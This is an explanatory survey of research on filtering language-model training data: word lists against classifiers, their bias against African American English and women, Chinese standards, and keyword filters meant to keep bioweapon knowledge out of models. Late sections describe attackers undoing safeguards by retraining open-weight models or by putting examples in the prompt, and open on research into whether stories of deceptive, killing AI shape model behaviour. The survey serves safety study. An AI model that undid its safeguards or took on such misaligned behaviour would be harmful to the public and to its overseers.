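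2. The team compared three language models with these scores and picked Llama 3.1. GPT-3.5 tended to score too low, while Claude 3 Haiku often scored too high and was the most likely to refuse. Llama 3.1 then labelled two million samples from 13 datasets.
3. The team trained Celadon on about 641,000 of those samples. Celadon is a small relative of BERT with a separate output for each category, and it needs 5 minutes to score 100,000 texts that take Llama 3.1 205 minutes.

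The people scoring texts deliberately disregarded slurs and other offensive words, and judged only what the text expressed. A word list does the opposite.

| Category | Training texts scored 0 | Accuracy | Weighted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race or origin | 93.4% | 95.1% | 73.4% |
| Gender or sexuality | 92.7% | 95.5% | 71.4% |
| Religion | 87.8% | 93.1% | 72.9% |
| Disability | 97.9% | 98.5% | 69.7% |
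| Violence | 63.8% | 79.9% | 74.5% |

*Celadon's results on about 133,000 held-out texts. Weighted accuracy allows for how common each score is.*

Arnett and colleagues point out that plain accuracy is misleading here. A program that always answered 0 would be right about 98% of the time on disability, so Celadon's 98.5% is only slightly better. All these figures also measure agreement with Llama 3.1, not with people. Llama 3.1 was very sensitive to descriptions of violent events, and Celadon may have learned the same sensitivity, which was one of the team's complaints about the older classifier.

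Celadon doesn't delete anything. A text with a total score of 3 or less stays as it is, unless all 3 points come from one category. In that case, or if the total is 4 to 6, Llama 3.1 writes a content warning for the text. If the total is 7 or more, Llama 3.1 rewrites the text to remove the toxic parts while keeping as much of the style as it can. Because no category can contribute more than 3 points, a text must score in at least three categories to reach 7. A newspaper article that called for violence against an ethnic group could get the highest score for both race and violence and still only receive a warning. Arnett and colleagues chose lenient thresholds to preserve the historical record, and expect other users to set their own.

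### What developers disclose

The corpora above are unusually well documented. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveys 55 technical reports on English language models, most found through leaderboards that rank models on ability or safety. It groups the methods for keeping harmful text out of training data into eight types.

| Kind | How it works | Examples |
|---|---|---|
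| Authoritative sources | Use only trusted collections, such as Wikipedia | BERT, RoBERTa |
| Document seeding | Collect pages that people have picked out, such as popular Reddit links | GPT-3, MPT-7B |
| Quality-based | Drop pages too unlike a set of good ones | Gopher, GLaM |
| Toxicity classifier | Drop text that a classifier scores as harmful | Qwen, OLMo (Dolma) |
| Rule-based | Drop text using word lists or other fixed rules | T5 (C4), Falcon, Gemma |
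| Website blocklist | Drop pages from listed sites | Falcon |
| Human involvement | Have people choose sources or supply data | BLOOM, LaMDA |
| Safety policy | Apply the developer's own standards | Gemini, Llama 3 |

*Categories from Stranisci and Hardmeier, with some of their examples.*

They found no mention of such filtering for another ten models, including GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2. GPT-4 is in this group by mistake, because the system card OpenAI published with its technical report describes using classifiers and a lexicon to reduce the amount of erotic text in the training data. Other reports mention filtering only in general terms. Google's report on Gemma, for example, has one short paragraph on using fixed rules and classifiers to remove harmful or low-quality content.

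In their survey, Stranisci and Hardmeier describe three periods. Developers of early models such as BERT gave little thought to harmful training text. After critics such as Bender and colleagues drew attention to it, some developers published both their methods and their data. More recently, most have stopped publishing these and have concentrated on correcting a model's behaviour after pretraining. Stranisci and Hardmeier don't count disclosures year by year, and their sample shifts from research models to commercial ones, so part of the decline may reflect a change in who builds the leading models.

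Some of the survey's sorting is also debatable. Llama 3 appears only under "safety policy", although Meta described a word count and website blocklists. The survey says the Pile's builders used a profanity checker to remove toxic text, but they used it to measure profanity. Because of errors like these, the survey is a better guide to the overall trend than to any one model.

Developers now disclose less, so outsiders can't repeat the C4 audit on newer models. Dodge and colleagues could identify the removed pages only because a version of C4 made without the word list was public. Stranisci and Hardmeier tested seven filters on fresh web pages, but this can't show what a company's private filter removed.

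### Government standards in China

Developers in China also have to consider what the government wants kept out of training data. On April 25, 2025, the country's State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) and its standards agency issued two national standards that took effect on November 1. *Cybersecurity technology—Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (SAMR, 2025), numbered GB/T 45654-2025, covers training data, models and safeguards, and has an appendix on the main risks in training data and model output. *Cybersecurity technology—Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (SAMR, 2025) covers how developers collect, prepare and use text for pretraining and fine-tuning.

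"Security" has a broad meaning in these documents. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, translated a draft of the training-data standard under the title *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*. In that draft, safety and security include protecting people from physical harm and preventing disinformation, but also censoring text that criticises Communist Party rule or makes China look bad. An earlier Chinese standard on generative AI, which CSET also translated, lists more than 30 risks. Some, such as biased algorithms and leaks of personal information, are also concerns in other countries. The standard also gives guidelines for answering questions about China's political system and history.

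Political criticism is harder to filter with a word list than pornographic spam, which has its own vocabulary. Criticism of a government policy uses mostly the same names and terms as an official defence of it. A list broad enough to catch the criticism would also remove much of the praise and neutral reporting, leaving a model with little knowledge of the subject. A narrow list of slogans and banned phrases would miss any critic who avoided them.

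It is uncertain how closely companies will follow the standards. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* is a 2026 translation of GB/T 45654-2025. The standard is much more detailed than an earlier draft on matters such as keeping personal information and unlicensed copyrighted works out of training data. In its introduction to the translation, CSET questions whether China can enforce the stricter measures while its AI companies compete so fiercely and release new models so quickly.

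## Word lists and classifiers compared, on text and in trained models

Developers have mostly chosen between word lists and learned filters without testing both on the same text, but a few research teams have done so. Only two of the studies below compared language models trained with and without word-list filtering, and only one of those compared the list directly with a classifier.

### Seven filters on the same web pages

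After surveying how developers filter data, Stranisci and Hardmeier tested which people seven filters removed from five samples of Common Crawl from August 2024. Each sample contained about 103,000 English documents and about 128,000 mentions of people. Software picked out personal names and matched them to Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia, to find each person's gender and origin. The "post-colonial" group broadly covers people from formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans.

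The two word lists were Shutterstock's and a version of Hatebase's that Davidson and colleagues refined. The three toxicity classifiers were Dolma's hate classifier, Perspective, and the profanity checker that the Pile's builders used. Two quality filters kept text that resembled either Wikipedia or OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users linked to.

| Filter | Western women | Western men | Post-colonial women | Post-colonial men |
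|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock list | 4.2% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| Hatebase terms | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Perspective | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Profanity checker | 0.89% | 0.21% | 0.52% | 0.22% |
| Dolma's hate classifier | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Quality (Wikipedia) | 12.7% | 15.1% | 11.2% | 17.2% |
| Quality (OpenWebText) | 33.1% | 44.6% | 33.4% | 42.6% |

*Share of mentions removed, averaged over the five samples, from Stranisci and Hardmeier.*

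Shutterstock's list removed far more than any toxicity classifier, but the gap depends partly on the settings. Perspective and the profanity checker flagged a sentence only if it scored at least 0.8, and a lower cutoff would have flagged more. Nobody labelled the sentences by hand, so the table shows how much each tool removed but not how often it was right.

The most frequent matches suggest that both lists produced many false positives. One of Shutterstock's five most frequently matched words is also a short form of Richard, which is bound to cause false positives in a test built from sentences that name people. Hatebase's top five included "slave", "of white" and "married to", the last of which appears in many harmless biographies.

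The classifiers didn't agree much with each other either. Perspective flagged 459 sentences, the profanity checker 2,155 and Dolma's classifier 2,649. The profanity checker flagged 90% of the sentences Perspective did, but only 35.8% of those Dolma's classifier did. The profanity checker and Dolma's classifier agreed on only about a quarter of the sentences that at least one of them flagged. A developer who replaces a word list with a toxicity classifier will therefore remove quite different text depending on which classifier they choose.

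Quality filters are no substitute for word lists or toxicity classifiers. The Wikipedia-based filter removed 15% of all sentences but less than 10% of those the lists or classifiers had flagged. The OpenWebText filter removed 45% of all sentences and 31% of the flagged ones. In both cases, deleting the same number of sentences at random would have removed more of the flagged ones.

### Mentions of women

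With every word list and toxicity classifier, a group of women lost the largest share of its mentions. Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that these filters systematically worsen women's under-representation.

Some of the differences are too small to conclude much from. With Perspective, the gap between Western women and everyone else is four or five mentions per sample. The Hatebase terms removed a smaller share of mentions of Western women than of post-colonial men. The gap is clearest for Shutterstock's list, the profanity checker and Dolma's classifier, which each removed mentions of Western women at about two to four times the rate for Western men.

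These gaps hardly change the make-up of the text because the filters remove so little. Women accounted for 21.5% of mentions before filtering, so most of the imbalance was already in the web text. Women's share was 21.2% after filtering with Shutterstock's list and 24.7% after the OpenWebText filter, which removed mentions of men at a higher rate.

The filters also removed some material they are meant to remove. Among Western women, pornographic actor was the most common occupation in the removed mentions, though it wasn't among the five most common before filtering. Among post-colonial women, the occupation of model was over-represented in the removed mentions. Stranisci and Hardmeier accept that removing such material isn't necessarily harmful, though it does affect particular kinds of people.

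The experiment covers only people well known enough to have a Wikidata entry, so it can't detect the loss of pages about gay people or Muslims in general, the kind of loss the C4 audit looked for. The lists and toxicity classifiers in this experiment also removed single sentences, whereas Google's rule for C4 would have removed the whole page, including its mentions of other people.

### Sixteen learned filters and African American English

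Deas and colleagues found that 13 of 16 learned filters favoured White-aligned English over AAE. This is weaker evidence than it sounds against the hope that classifiers will fix the bias of word lists, though it is often the first objection raised.

The team took equal numbers of AAE and White-aligned documents from RedPajama-v2, using the same dialect model as the C4 audit and keeping only documents that it rated at least 80% likely to be in one variety. They ran every filter on both sets and put the scores on a common scale with

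*z* = (*x* − *μ*)/*σ*,

where *x* is a document's score, *μ* is the filter's average score and *σ* is the standard deviation. They reversed the sign where necessary so that a higher *z* always meant that the filter was likelier to keep the document. Then they compared the two averages.

A lower average score doesn't necessarily mean a higher removal rate, because removal depends on the cutoff. If a developer sets the cutoff well below both averages, the filter may remove few documents in either variety. Fourteen of the 16 filters rate some form of quality, one detects English, and only one, Dolma's, detects toxicity, so the test provides little evidence about toxicity classifiers as a group.

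The sample is a bigger problem, because native speakers had recognised AAE in less than a third of the C4 documents that the dialect model rated this highly. RedPajama-v2, which also comes from Common Crawl, probably contains the same lists of search terms and names, which a quality filter should score low. The documents labelled AAE were also about a third shorter on average, and length may affect some filters.

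A second test used more reliable sources of AAE: conversation transcripts, hip-hop lyrics and tweets. Eleven of the 16 filters were more likely to keep the transcripts than the lyrics or tweets, and 12 were more likely to keep tweets than lyrics. This is mildly reassuring, since the transcripts are closest to everyday speech. But the test had no matching White-aligned texts, so we can't tell from it whether the filters remove AAE more often than other English.

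Neither test included a word list. The C4 audit's removal rates and these average scores are different measures taken on different text, so comparing them doesn't show whether lists or learned filters penalize AAE more.

### Scoring a document by what might come next

Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, tried to get past vocabulary altogether. Their method, developed at the AI company Cohere, uses a language model to judge whether a document expresses a particular view:

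1. Researchers write a "trigger phrase" that sums up the view they want to remove, such as "Antifa is anti-American".
2. Software adds the phrase to the end of an excerpt from the start of each document.
3. A language model calculates log *p*(*t* | *d*), where *p*(*t* | *d*) is the probability that the phrase *t* would follow the excerpt *d*.
4. The software removes the document if the result is above a cutoff.

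A racist slogan is a more likely continuation of a racist rant than of a recipe, so a rant can score high without containing any listed word. The team used a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and smaller ones didn't reliably find the right documents. Phrases about politics worked better than phrases about sexism or homophobia, possibly because the corpus contained so much news.

Eleven people from the company labelled a sample of the results. Of the documents the method proposed to remove, 9.4% were harmful, 5.9% discussed or argued against harmful views, and 83.2% were harmless. Of those it proposed to keep, 0.7% were harmful. The documents it proposed to remove were thus about 14 times as likely to be harmful, but precision was below 10% because harmful documents were rare to begin with. One page removed because of the "Antifa" phrase was a newspaper's rules asking readers to be civil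 in their comments.

The team then trained models with 355 million parameters on different versions of the corpus. For this experiment, it used an older word list from Carnegie Mellon University instead of Shutterstock's, after removing words that merely identify a group.

| Training data | Last words guessed correctly | Perplexity on news sentences | Maximum toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 68.0% | 41.3 | 0.93 |
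| Word list | 62.2% | 46.7 | 0.88 |
| Word list, then trigger phrases | 67.5% | 43.5 | 0.78 |

*Results from Ngo and colleagues. The first test, LAMBADA, asks for the last word of a passage. Lower is better in the other two columns.*

The word list appears to have done a lot of damage for a small reduction in toxicity, but the third model's result casts doubt on this. That model was trained on text filtered with the same list and then filtered further, yet it did almost as well as the first. If the pages removed by the list were essential for these tests, the third model should have done badly too. The additional filter may have improved the data, as Ngo and colleagues believe. However, removing another few percent of documents seems unlikely to recover more than five points, and the second model's result may be partly due to chance.

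In a separate pair of smaller models, the one trained on list-filtered text did 2.8 points worse on LAMBADA than the one trained on unfiltered text. The team had noticed that 2.3% of the news sentences contained blocked words, and suggested that such tests unfairly favor models that have learned offensive language. But the gap stayed the same when they removed test examples with blocked words. So filtering with the list probably hurts performance, for a reason the experiment didn't identify.

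### The list against Perspective in trained models

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* has the most direct comparison. Its researchers trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on the Pile and on C4 without its word-list filter, then trained others on versions of both datasets filtered either with Shutterstock's word list or with the Perspective classifier at various cutoffs.

They tested how often each model wrote toxic text when given toxic and non-toxic prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts* and a third set of prompts about gender, race and religion. They also fine-tuned each model to recognise toxic text and tested it on four sets of labelled examples.

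| Filter | C4 kept | Toxic writing | Recognising toxicity | Pile kept | Toxic writing | Recognising toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective, 0.7 | 85.8% | −23.8% | −1.6% | 90.8% | −18.1% | −1.0% |
| Perspective, 0.5 | 75.8% | −35.0% | −1.8% | 80.7% | −26.7% | −1.6% |
| Perspective, 0.3 | 60.8% | −52.1% | −5.2% | 60.1% | −31.1% | −2.7% |
| Shutterstock list | 78.6% | −25.6% | −1.8% | 70.7% | −28.0% | −1.6% |

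*Average change relative to a model trained on the unfiltered corpus. A fall is good for toxic writing and bad for recognition.*

The filters in the table are most fairly compared at equal amounts of text removed. On C4, the list removed 21.4% of the text and reduced toxic writing by 25.6%. A Perspective filter that removed the same amount would have reduced it by about 32%, assuming the effect changes evenly between cutoffs. On the Pile, the same calculation gives about 29% for Perspective and 28% for the list.

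The classifier was therefore somewhat better on C4 and about equal on the Pile. The comparison favored the classifier, Perspective, because it scored the models' writing as well as filtering their training data. The word list did surprisingly well, given that it was made for a search box. It does reduce toxic output, so the case against it seems to rest on the harmless text it removes.

The differences are small enough for chance to matter. The researchers trained only one model for each filter, and some stricter filters gave worse results. On the Pile, for example, toxic prompts produced toxic text 80.4% of the time with a Perspective cutoff of 0.9 and 83.3% of the time with the stricter cutoff of 0.7. With the word list, the figure was 76.1%, lower than with any Perspective cutoff tested.

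### Losing the ability to recognise toxicity

Both kinds of filter made the models worse at recognising toxic text. This is a drawback for a developer who wants to use the same model to moderate comments, since a model needs examples of abuse in its training data to recognise it. The loss was small at most settings, but these models were also trained later on labelled examples, which should have made up for some of what the filters removed.

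On C4, Perspective filtering also lowered scores on question answering, by 1.2% at a cutoff of 0.7 and 2.7% at 0.3. The researchers note that having less text to train on could explain this. When they instead removed the 8% of text that Perspective rated least toxic, question answering improved by 1.7% and toxicity recognition by 1.4%, which having less text can't explain. Toxic writing also rose by 15.6%. They gave no question-answering results for the list-filtered models.

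Quality filtering also increased toxic writing, by 7% to 11%, even though it removed text. The researchers found that books scored high for quality and contained more swearing and sex than other sources. Stranisci and Hardmeier's quality filters similarly kept flagged sentences.

The paper advises developers to prioritise recognising toxicity during pretraining and to deal with toxic writing afterwards. The advice depends on developers being able to suppress toxic writing without much harm, which earlier experiments had already called into question.

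### What detoxification costs minority groups

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained 1.4-billion-parameter DeepMind models on C4 after removing documents with high Perspective scores, using three different cutoffs. They started from the usual version of C4, which had already been filtered with Shutterstock's list, so the experiment tested adding a classifier to the list.

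They used loss to measure how well the models predicted text. Loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability a model gives to the token that actually comes next. If the loss rises by 0.1, the model gives the right token about 10% less probability on average.

| Training data | C4 documents kept | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts | Loss on least toxic text | Loss on most toxic text |
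|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further filter | 100% | 0.87 | 0.44 | 2.30 | 2.62 |
| Cutoff 0.2 | 85% | 0.63 | 0.28 | 2.33 | 3.16 |
| Cutoff 0.1 | 57% | 0.56 | 0.20 | 2.32 | 3.28 |
| Cutoff 0.05 | 22% | 0.41 | 0.17 | 2.47 | 3.52 |

*Results from Welbl and colleagues. The prompt columns give the share with at least one toxic continuation out of 25.*

These cutoffs are very strict. Only 0.6% of C4 documents scored 0.5 or more, so most of what the team removed was probably harmless. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, a cutoff of 0.5 removed 24% of the text in C4. That copy of C4 hadn't been filtered with the word list, but the difference is too large for the list to explain, and the two teams probably scored documents in different ways. Other projects can't simply reuse a Perspective cutoff from one paper.

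At the strictest setting, the model predicted C4 about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size. Filtering also raised the loss more on text about some groups than others. Sentences about male and female actors had nearly the same loss before filtering (3.412 and 3.414), but filtering raised it more for those about women. The loss also rose more for text about minority ethnic groups than for text about European Americans, and it rose most for text about Hispanic Americans. AAE tweets started with a much higher loss than White-aligned ones (5.53 against 4.77), and filtering widened the gap.

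Human raters agreed that the filtered models were less toxic. But after the strongest interventions, they judged most of the continuations that Perspective still scored above 0.75 to be harmless. Of the strictest model's continuations that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". Developers who kept filtering until Perspective flagged nothing more would by then be removing mostly harmless text that it had scored as toxic.

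Perspective also exaggerated a difference between dialects. It flagged continuations as toxic for 22% of AAE prompts and 14% of White-aligned prompts after the strictest filtering. Human raters gave average toxicity scores of 0.02 and 0.04 to continuations from the same model, a difference well within the margin of error.

Loss has the opposite weakness and can miss bias. Welbl and colleagues proved this for filters that check a model's finished text and reject some of it. If such a filter accepts at least a share *ε* of what the model writes, it can't raise the loss per token on a document of *n* tokens by more than

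−(ln *ε*)/*n*.

With *ε* at 1% and *n* at 100, the limit is 0.046. A filter could reject nearly everything the model wrote about women and barely change the model's loss on text about them. So a small gap in loss isn't evidence that a filter is fair, though a large one is good evidence of bias.

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found similar damage from methods that act after pretraining. They applied four to GPT-2: further training on non-toxic text, steering with a classifier, mixing in the probabilities of a smaller model (a method called GeDi), and generating ten replies and keeping the least toxic. To compare dialects, they used pairs of harmless tweets with the same meaning, one in AAE and one in White-aligned English. A difference in subject therefore can't explain the result, though it could in most of the dialect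 studies.

Steering multiplied GPT-2's perplexity by 2.1 on harmless White-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned a minority identity. With no detoxification, perplexity on AAE was already about three times the White-aligned figure. The ratio rose to almost 400 as the team increased GeDi's strength, though few developers would accept a model in that state. The team used a hundredth of GeDi's default strength for the main comparison because the default made perplexity nearly infinite.

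Crowd workers then compared the detoxified models' continuations of 100 tweets with ordinary GPT-2's. They rated the detoxified text less toxic but usually less fluent, and when the prompt was in AAE, text from all four methods tended to go off topic. All four methods relied on labelled comments rather than word lists. Xu and colleagues blame those comments, because AAE and minority identities appear too often among the toxic examples.

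### Adding toxic text on purpose

If removing toxic text makes a model worse at recognising toxicity, adding some might make toxicity easier to control. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of C4 plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The posts made up between 0% and 25% of the data, with two models trained on each mixture.

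Their argument is about how a model stores concepts. It represents each one roughly as a direction in its activations, but it has more concepts than dimensions, so some of the directions must overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a concept *i* as

*E*ᵢ = max |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ|,

where *v*ᵢ is the concept's direction, scaled to a length of 1, and the maximum is over every other concept *j*. The result is 0 if the direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it coincides with another or points exactly the opposite way. When toxicity is badly entangled with something harmless, pushing a model away from toxicity also pushes it away from the harmless concept.

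In a tiny model with 12 patterns to store in four dimensions, rare patterns were more entangled than common ones, and became less entangled as the team added examples of them. In the larger models, the team measured entanglement only indirectly, by testing how well a simple classifier could detect toxic text from the activations of each attention head, one of the parts that make up a layer. Average accuracy was about one percentage point higher in the model with the most 4chan data, and more of its heads gave especially high accuracy.

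They then tried to make the models less toxic. The main method, inference-time intervention, shifts the activations of 30 attention heads away from the toxic direction as the model generates text.

| Method | C4 only | 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 / 31.2 | 49.5 / 46.1 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 / 31.0 | 29.1 / 24.8 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 / 24.8 | 16.3 / 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 / 13.3 | 2.6 / 7.1 |
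| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 / 28.0 | 37.6 / 25.8 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 / 29.7 | 27.5 / 13.0 |

*Toxicity from 0 to 100 on prompts from* ToxiGen *and* RealToxicityPrompts*, from Li and colleagues.*

The 4chan model started out more toxic than the C4 model but was less toxic after every kind of correction. The benefit was largest for steering and for training on preferred answers, and small for ordinary fine-tuning. With weak steering, the 4chan model's loss on ordinary web text was 2.65, only slightly higher than the steered C4 model's 2.63. Strong steering raised its loss much more, to 3.23, compared with 2.88 for the C4 model. When 4chan made up more than 10% of the training data, the steered models became more toxic again, though they were still less toxic than the steered C4 model.

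The team also attacked the models with prompts that software had designed to get harmful answers. With strong steering, 38.5% of attacks on the 4chan model succeeded, compared with 46% for the C4 model. The difference of 15 prompts out of 200 could easily be due to chance.

Li and colleagues' experiment doesn't settle whether to filter toxic text, though they call their answer definitive. The models were small and trained on at most 26 billion tokens, and the results were measured with Perspective. A developer who released the weights of a model trained this way before correcting it would be releasing a more toxic model. Adding 4chan posts also differs from restoring what Shutterstock's list removed from C4, which included medical pages and court rulings as well as pornography. The experiment does give a good reason to test a model after all of its training, because the models' ranking reversed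 after correction.

### Which faults belong to word lists

Some mistakes come from matching words and would disappear with a better tool. A classifier that reads whole sentences can learn that "married to" is harmless and that "Dick" can be short for Richard. On C4, Shutterstock's list, which has only one setting, also gave a worse trade-off than the Perspective classifier.

Replacing the list with a classifier wouldn't remove the other drawbacks. Filtering with Perspective made models worse at predicting AAE and text about women and minorities, and filtering with either tool made them worse at recognising toxicity. A list's bias is easier to fix, though, because its maker can remove the word that causes it.

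None of these experiments measured how much of the damage to minority text in a trained model comes from a word list. Welbl and colleagues started from text that had already been through the list, while Xu and colleagues left the pretraining data alone. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* compared list-filtered and classifier-filtered models, but only on toxicity. An experiment to measure the list's effect would train several models on each of three versions of C4: one without the list, one with it, and one that a classifier had cut to the same size. Testing the models on Xu and colleagues' paired tweets would show how much each filter harmed AAE, and human raters could judge the models' writing without relying on Perspective. A current language model with written instructions would also be worth including as a fourth filter, since the classifiers in these comparisons are mostly older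 and much simpler.

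## Keyword lists for dangerous knowledge and for writing about AI

In 2025, researchers began using word lists to keep whole subjects out of a model's training data. Developers had used older lists mainly to keep models from writing obscenities. The new lists were meant to keep a model from learning certain facts, such as those useful for making a biological weapon, or from picking up bad behavior, such as acting like the murderous computers in science fiction.

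That year, Anthropic said it could not rule out that its Claude Opus 4 model would significantly help people with basic scientific training to make or use chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind and OpenAI gave similar warnings about their own models. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can at least screen the requests and the answers. If it releases the model's weights, anyone can download and retrain the model, and the company can neither screen how the copies are used nor recall them.

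Developers add most safeguards for such models after pretraining, when the models have already learned the dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues report that several hundred or fewer steps of further training can consistently undo these safeguards. They reasoned that if a model had never learned the material, an attacker would have to teach it that material from scratch.

Word lists suit technical subjects better than rudeness, because people can be cruel in ordinary words, but it is hard to explain a laboratory technique without naming it. A list of technical terms should therefore miss little relevant text, though it will also match many harmless papers.

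### A list written by a language model

O'Brien and colleagues, who work mainly at the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, started from a published collection of biology papers. It has 24,453 papers on subjects close to bioweapons research, which are themselves fairly harmless, and 66,360 on other biology. They made the list in three steps:

1. The language model Llama 3.3 70B read 15,231 of the papers on risky subjects and picked out scientific terms that were unlikely to appear in general text.
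2. The same model looked at each term by itself and judged whether it was relevant to biological risk.
3. The team kept a term only if the risky papers accounted for at least 40% of its appearances in the collection.

This left 6,178 terms. The third step compared risky papers only with other biology papers, so a term could pass it and still be common in the news. The team anticipated part of this problem and told Llama to leave out words that the COVID-19 pandemic had made familiar. Even so, a random sample of 100 terms from the finished list includes the plural of one of the forbidden words, along with the names of standard laboratory supplies and of an entire research field.

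The filter acted on any document with at least two of the terms. O'Brien and colleagues give that threshold four times but once write "more than two", which would mean at least three. Two is almost certainly right, since their detailed descriptions of both versions of the filter use it.

The simpler version deleted every document that reached the threshold, while the two-stage version left the final decision on those documents to a learned classifier. The team trained the classifier, a relative of BERT, on 198,184 documents. Most of the labelled examples were scientific papers, so the team had a smaller Llama model rewrite some of them as lectures, exams and magazine-style articles to teach the classifier to recognise the same knowledge in other forms.

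### What the filter removed

The list had high recall (about 98%) but low precision (44% to 58% in tests). Used alone, it removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents, or about 34.5 million out of 410 million. If its precision on the open web was closer to 11%, about 30 million of the removed documents were harmless.

The team also filtered the text for a final stage of training on 50 billion tokens. This text contained more science and more questions and answers than the main corpus. The list alone removed 9.36% of the documents. Adding the classifier as a second filter reduced this to 4.96% with a cutoff of 0.0105, and to 2.02% with a cutoff of 0.5. The team used the lower cutoff for its main experiments, so even a very low score could be enough for a document to be removed.

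The two-stage filter therefore made some obvious mistakes. It deleted a news report on oil prices that mentioned a new variant of the COVID-19 virus, and a Wikipedia article about a college basketball tournament cut short by the pandemic. The classifier read long documents in chunks and rejected the whole document if any chunk scored above the cutoff. This makes long documents more likely to be rejected, as C4's any-match rule does.

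### What the filtered models knew

The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, repeating some of the filtered text to reach that total. They then tested the models on multiple-choice questions about the risky subjects. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the standard questions, compared with 25% for guessing, so the team dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. In a second test, the team gave the model one option at a time and checked which it assigned the highest probability.

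| Filter for the main text | Filter for the final stage | Multiple choice | Options hidden | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| List | List | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| List | List and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| List and classifier | List and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| List and classifier | List | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

*Results from O'Brien and colleagues. Low scores are the aim in the third and fourth columns, and high scores in the last.*

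With the options hidden, every filtered model did about as well as guessing. On multiple choice, they stayed well above the 25% expected by chance, perhaps because they had learned test-taking tricks that still worked on some of the questions that were kept.

The classifier made little difference to what the models knew about the risky subjects. It seems to have helped general ability, but nearly all of that gain comes from LAMBADA, one of the four general tests, where scores ranged from 47% to 54%. When the other three are averaged, every filtered model was within a point of the unfiltered one. So there is little sign in the benchmarks that deleting tens of millions of harmless documents did any damage. But the benchmarks are also poorly suited to detecting such damage, because a model that had lost much of what people have written about epidemics could still do well on questions about everyday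 physics or the ending of a story.

### Retraining the filtered models

To imitate an attacker, the team retrained the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens from the risky papers, which took about 17 hours on two high-end processors. The filtered models resisted this retraining for more than ten times as long as models with the best existing safeguards. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, trains a finished model to disrupt its own processing of dangerous text. Even retraining on harmless Wikipedia articles quickly made it stop working, but had no effect on the filtered models' scores.

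O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps isn't much, since anyone able to run a hundred could run thousands. They think an attacker would have more trouble getting good training text. The collection they used and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to make.

Filtering gave no protection when the missing facts were in the prompt. On 1,000 new questions, the filtered models did well when the prompt included a summary of the relevant paper. Circuit breaking prevented this, and combining it with filtering gave the best results across most attacks. But no combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the paper. A person who can find the right paper may have little need for the model, though, so this gap may be less serious than it looks.

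In addition to filtering, the team had Claude rewrite the risky biology papers with wrong details and trained models on the results. This was no better than filtering alone and often raised the models' scores on the risky questions.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on facts because each fact comes from a small number of documents. They doubt that it works on tendencies, such as rudeness or a willingness to go along with harmful requests, which need no special knowledge. They tested this on two models from Maini and colleagues (2025), one of them trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful material. The filtered model was only slightly harder to retrain to obey harmful requests, and it was much easier to make it obey them by putting examples of obedience in the prompt. Li and colleagues' experiment with 4chan posts suggests the same distinction between facts and tendencies.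 All these models were small, so the distinction is still a hypothesis, but it fits the evidence so far.

### Seventeen bad keywords

A few entries with everyday meanings can make a technical keyword list much less precise. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report*, from the networking company Cisco, describes a keyword search for cybersecurity text in collections of example prompts that developers use to teach models to follow instructions. Seventeen of the 795 keywords, including "policy", "sandbox" and several abbreviations with other meanings, caused many false matches. The team stopped counting these keywords when deciding whether a prompt matched.

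A classifier then checked the matches, as in O'Brien and colleagues' two-stage filter. The share it accepted varied enormously between collections, even with the same keywords.

| Collection | Prompts matched | Accepted by the classifier | Words per matched prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenOrca | 37,451 | 23% | 175 |
| Tülu 2 | 8,021 | 54% | 135 |
| Tülu 3 | 17,264 | 76% | 85 |
| Nemotron chat | 806 | 88% | 50 |
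| Alpaca | 172 | 98% | 8 |

*Calculated from the Cisco report's counts. The last column is a rough figure, from the average number of matches and the average share of words that matched.*

Keyword matches were less informative in longer prompts. In an eight-word request, a security term is probably the subject, but in a long passage it may be incidental. C4's list had the same problem with long web pages, and removing ambiguous keywords doesn't solve it. Length may not be the only cause, because the collections also differ in subject and nobody checked the classifier's decisions by hand across the whole set.

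Cisco's false matches only distorted an estimate, but a filter for dangerous knowledge that used the same 17 entries could have deleted much writing about government policy and children's playgrounds.

### Removing text about AI

*Alignment Pretraining* tested a word list that targeted a tendency in a model's behavior rather than a body of facts. Pretraining data includes a lot of text about AI, including stories in which machines deceive and kill people, and developers later tell the model that it is an AI. The team, led by Geodesic Research, wanted to know whether the model then behaves like the machines in those stories. If so, training data about misaligned AI, meaning AI that acts against its developers' intentions, would help produce such AI.

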